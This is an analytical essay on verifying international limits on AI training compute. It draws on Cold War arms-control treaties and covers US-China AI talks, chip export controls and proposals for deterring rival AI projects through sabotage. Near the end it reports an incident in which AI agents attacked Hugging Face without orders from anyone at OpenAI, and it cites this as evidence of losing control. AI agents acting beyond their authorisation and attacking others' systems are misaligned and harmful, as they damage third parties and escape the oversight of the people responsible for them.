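In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, as Aditya Sinha points out in a column in The New Indian Express, because other states could not detect them reliably from a distance. Negotiators had tried to ban those too, but Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow offered no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and each superpower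 carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

Satellites can detect the largest data centres, as they can atmospheric nuclear tests. A treaty that limited only the training runs that need such sites would be fairly easy to check, but developers could put more effort into better algorithms, smaller runs and using more compute for inference, just as the superpowers put more effort into underground tests after they banned atmospheric ones.

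In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles but failed to agree. Eight years later, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they froze the number of missile launchers. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe disagree because American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962. At that time, space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still used open pads, so analysts could tell them apart.

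If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make AI easier to check by changing how companies build data centres, even without better sensors. A site that can run models but physically can't train large ones would be easier to check, like an open launch pad. Engineers would still have to show that nobody could quickly convert the site to train large models.

SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted their missiles with several warheads each. Limits on AI chips would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

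Amodei has offered SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Sinha objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way satellites can count missiles. SALT is a much better precedent for limiting chips than for limiting the speed of self-improvement.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes of negotiation: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to give up its own advantage to sign it. So China could be right to suspect that Washington wants an advantage from a compute deal, and the deal could still have value for China.

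Detecting a violation is only useful if somebody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to ignore violations to protect the negotiating process. The history of the ABM Treaty partly supports this. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar that broke the treaty. Washington protested publicly but stayed in the treaty, and Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989.

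Six years would be far too long for AI. But a state that discovered cheating could respond much faster than in the nuclear case, because companies that still own their chips could resume training within days or weeks, while building new missiles takes years.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because the missiles were small and could be moved at night on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and secret factories.

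The negotiators settled on narrower access. The United States proposed to monitor just one Soviet missile factory continuously, using a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons.

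This is the best evidence that rivals can give each other access without revealing too much. Politics also helped, since Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted better relations. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible. States that expect to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification.

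Sensors that measure a chip's electric current could serve the same purpose as the factory sensor, because they reveal what kind of work the chip is doing but not the content of that work. But unlike a missile, which can't change its type after it leaves the factory, a chip can switch from serving customers to training within minutes, so inspectors would have to keep measuring for as long as the treaty lasted.

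The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2021 President Biden extended the treaty unconditionally for five years, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension to pressure Russia to negotiate, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*.

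In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the United States and Russia had by then abandoned the INF Treaty and two other agreements. New START expired in February 2026.

The inspectors' methods still worked, but the governments stopped letting them in. A compute treaty that depended on foreign staff inside data centres could end just as suddenly. A chip registry would last longer, because each side would keep its records of the chips already made. Those records would become less useful as factories produced more chips.

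President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned them altogether but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992.

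This is the most discouraging case for a country thinking of regulating alone. The Soviet Union did not follow American restraint with its own. Some Soviet officials reportedly thought the renunciation was a trick, and a rival has little reason to match restraint it can't see.

But the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons first, because it expected little military benefit from them and had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. American officials who think AI will decide the balance of power have more reason to worry about a secret Chinese project.

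Like a germ culture, a finished AI model is easy to copy and can be used in a small, ordinary-looking building. The chips used to train it are harder to hide, because a frontier training run needs thousands of them, and chips such as the H100 have to be manufactured. Compute limits should therefore be easier to check than the biological treaty, as long as dangerous training still takes large numbers of chips.

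### How does Beijing see American monitoring?

Chinese officials already suspect that American chips could be used for spying. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and cited calls in Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or remote off switches. Chinese officials may also have wanted to help Huawei, so the summons doesn't show how much they feared the chips.

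Still, location checks designed to catch smugglers use much the same technology as location checks for a treaty. The difference is who receives the results. If only Nvidia and the US government receive them, Beijing has good reason to call the checks surveillance. It might accept the same checks if both governments could examine the code, and if servers that neither controlled alone reported only whether a chip was where its owner had declared it. Americans would want similar assurances about Huawei's chips.

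The slowdown proposals of September 2026 met similar distrust. Qi quotes Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, as warning that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, accused Americans of assuming that others would treat them as Americans would treat others.

According to The Insider's summary of a Washington Post report, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote an article accusing some countries of using "national security" as an excuse to cut others off from advanced technology. The Insider presents the article as a response to Amodei, but it appeared on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, so Chen had probably written it earlier, with chip controls in mind.

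Other Chinese statements left more room for talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a post by China's state broadcaster, from around the start of September, that many observers took as setting out Beijing's terms:

- The two sides must separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition.
- The United States must show that any rules bind its own companies too, including through outside audits.

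The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes the United States has largely met the second condition. American models already face an informal licensing system that exempts Chinese open-weight models, and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. That assessment is too generous because the licensing rules are secret, so China can't check how strict they are.

The think tank's better argument is that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten its rule. Party leaders may think that an American company under pressure from investors is most likely to produce such an AI. If so, they would want to know what American laboratories are doing, even if they trusted nobody in Washington. Xi Jinping has also called for keeping AI "always under human control", but neither his statement nor the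 party's motive commits China to limits on training.

### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

Bessent gave the opposite view on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month he led the American side in talks with Beijing, which by September 21 had covered AI as well as trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive." Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

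According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he wanted the next round of dialogue to reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. It would take place at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He warned that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

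The day before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the alert channel had been announced, but neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The leaders' next chance to meet was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The agenda is much narrower than advocates of pacing wanted, and nothing on Bessent's November list would limit training. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for September, including an emergency line, a shared definition of a genuine security threat and a working group on pacing. Washington and Beijing agreed on the emergency line, and the exchange on testing covers part of the working group's task.

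The dialogue also does not verify anything so far. Each government decides which of its incidents to report, so it could hide one by staying silent. But such modest steps sometimes come before larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

Talks on testing could also give the two sides a common way to measure dangerous capabilities, which a treaty would need. The talks could begin with past incidents. Helen Toner, quoted by the Center for American Progress, calls the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" yet of what losing control could look like. A technical briefing on the attack would reveal little that would help China catch up, and might do more than any declaration to convince Chinese officials that the American worry is real.

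### Can Washington deny chips to China and still get a deal?

Amodei wants to hold China back with chip controls while inviting it to coordinate. Sinha sees a contradiction in this and notes that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips but only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

Export controls conflict with verification. They add to Beijing's suspicion that it is being contained, and the longer they last, the more of China's compute may come from factories that only Chinese inspectors can enter.

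The Cold War suggests that rivals can reach an agreement even when one is putting pressure on the other. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on missiles of this kind. When the deployments began in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They came back in 1985, and the INF Treaty, signed two years later, eliminated both sides' missiles of this kind. People disagree about whether to credit the deployments or Gorbachev, but the pressure didn't prevent a deal.

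NATO told the Soviet Union from the start which concessions could make the new missiles unnecessary. The United States has made no such offer on chips, though the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes could serve as one. Its inspection agency would check safeguards and help members share the benefits of AI, so members would get something besides inspections.

Chips are useful for bargaining only if China wants them, can't easily get them otherwise, and believes that Washington will keep its side of the deal. Chatham House doubts all three, and would also restrict who can use advanced models through the cloud and how heavily they can use them.

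The objection about demand is the weakest. Chinese companies still pay a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips, although Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that the government would tolerate some shortage. The objection about reliability is more serious. Trump has reversed chip policy several times, and the measures before Congress in December would make it harder for any president to offer China better chips in return for inspections. If Washington can't make that offer, its chip controls only deny China chips and don't help it negotiate verification.

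The offer would also reduce the United States' lead. Inspections could limit the loss by confirming that the chips were used only to serve customers. But if the deal collapsed, as New START did, China would keep the chips and could train models on them, which is a reason to offer rented chips instead.

So far, tighter controls have not ended the talks. The rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect during the Shenzhen summit, yet Trump and Xi still met. China is evidently willing to discuss alerts and testing despite substantial limits on its access to chips. It is much less clear whether it would also open its data centres to inspectors.

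### Could the threat of sabotage replace inspection?

Some strategists think that states could enforce restraint without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, calls its version of this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter any state from trying to dominate.

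Deterrence appeals to a country that regulates alone because it could slow its own companies and threaten to stop a rival that raced ahead. It could monitor the rival with spies and satellites, without the rival's consent.

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, analyses how states might deter such attacks. His analysis also shows that the attacks would be an unreliable way to enforce restraint. American AI is spread over many sites and companies, so crippling it would take far more than a few small strikes, and larger attacks could start a war.

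It may also be unclear who attacked. A state that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation, which makes minor sabotage tempting. A state that is behind may attack even if it expects retaliation in kind. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

Mutual sabotage is stable only if both sides stay vulnerable, as they are to each other's nuclear missiles. But companies protect their data centres against thieves and hackers anyway. Measures that would make it safer for the United States to slow down, such as better security against model theft, also make sabotage harder. Mueller notes that deliberately keeping American AI vulnerable would be physically and politically difficult because private companies own most of it.

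The rival would also have to know when to strike. It might act too late if it waited for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acted on a guess.

Sabotage would also make inspection harder. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it makes transparency more dangerous, because a rival could use a registry of data centres to choose targets. Governments that expect attacks have good reason to hide their chips, scatter them or move them underground, while a treaty requires them to gather chips at declared sites and leave them there.

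Defenders of the idea can answer that the threat exists whether or not anyone endorses it, and that fear of sabotage could push both governments towards a treaty. That fear might have this effect if each government promised not to attack sites that inspectors had approved. Without such a promise, a state may reason as Saddam did and refuse inspections because of how the other side would use the results.

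Accidents are another danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July acted without orders from anyone at OpenAI. If American agents broke into a Chinese laboratory in the same way, Beijing might mistake the accident for sabotage and retaliate. The alert channel could help prevent that if officials on both sides have agreed beforehand who answers it and what evidence they will share.
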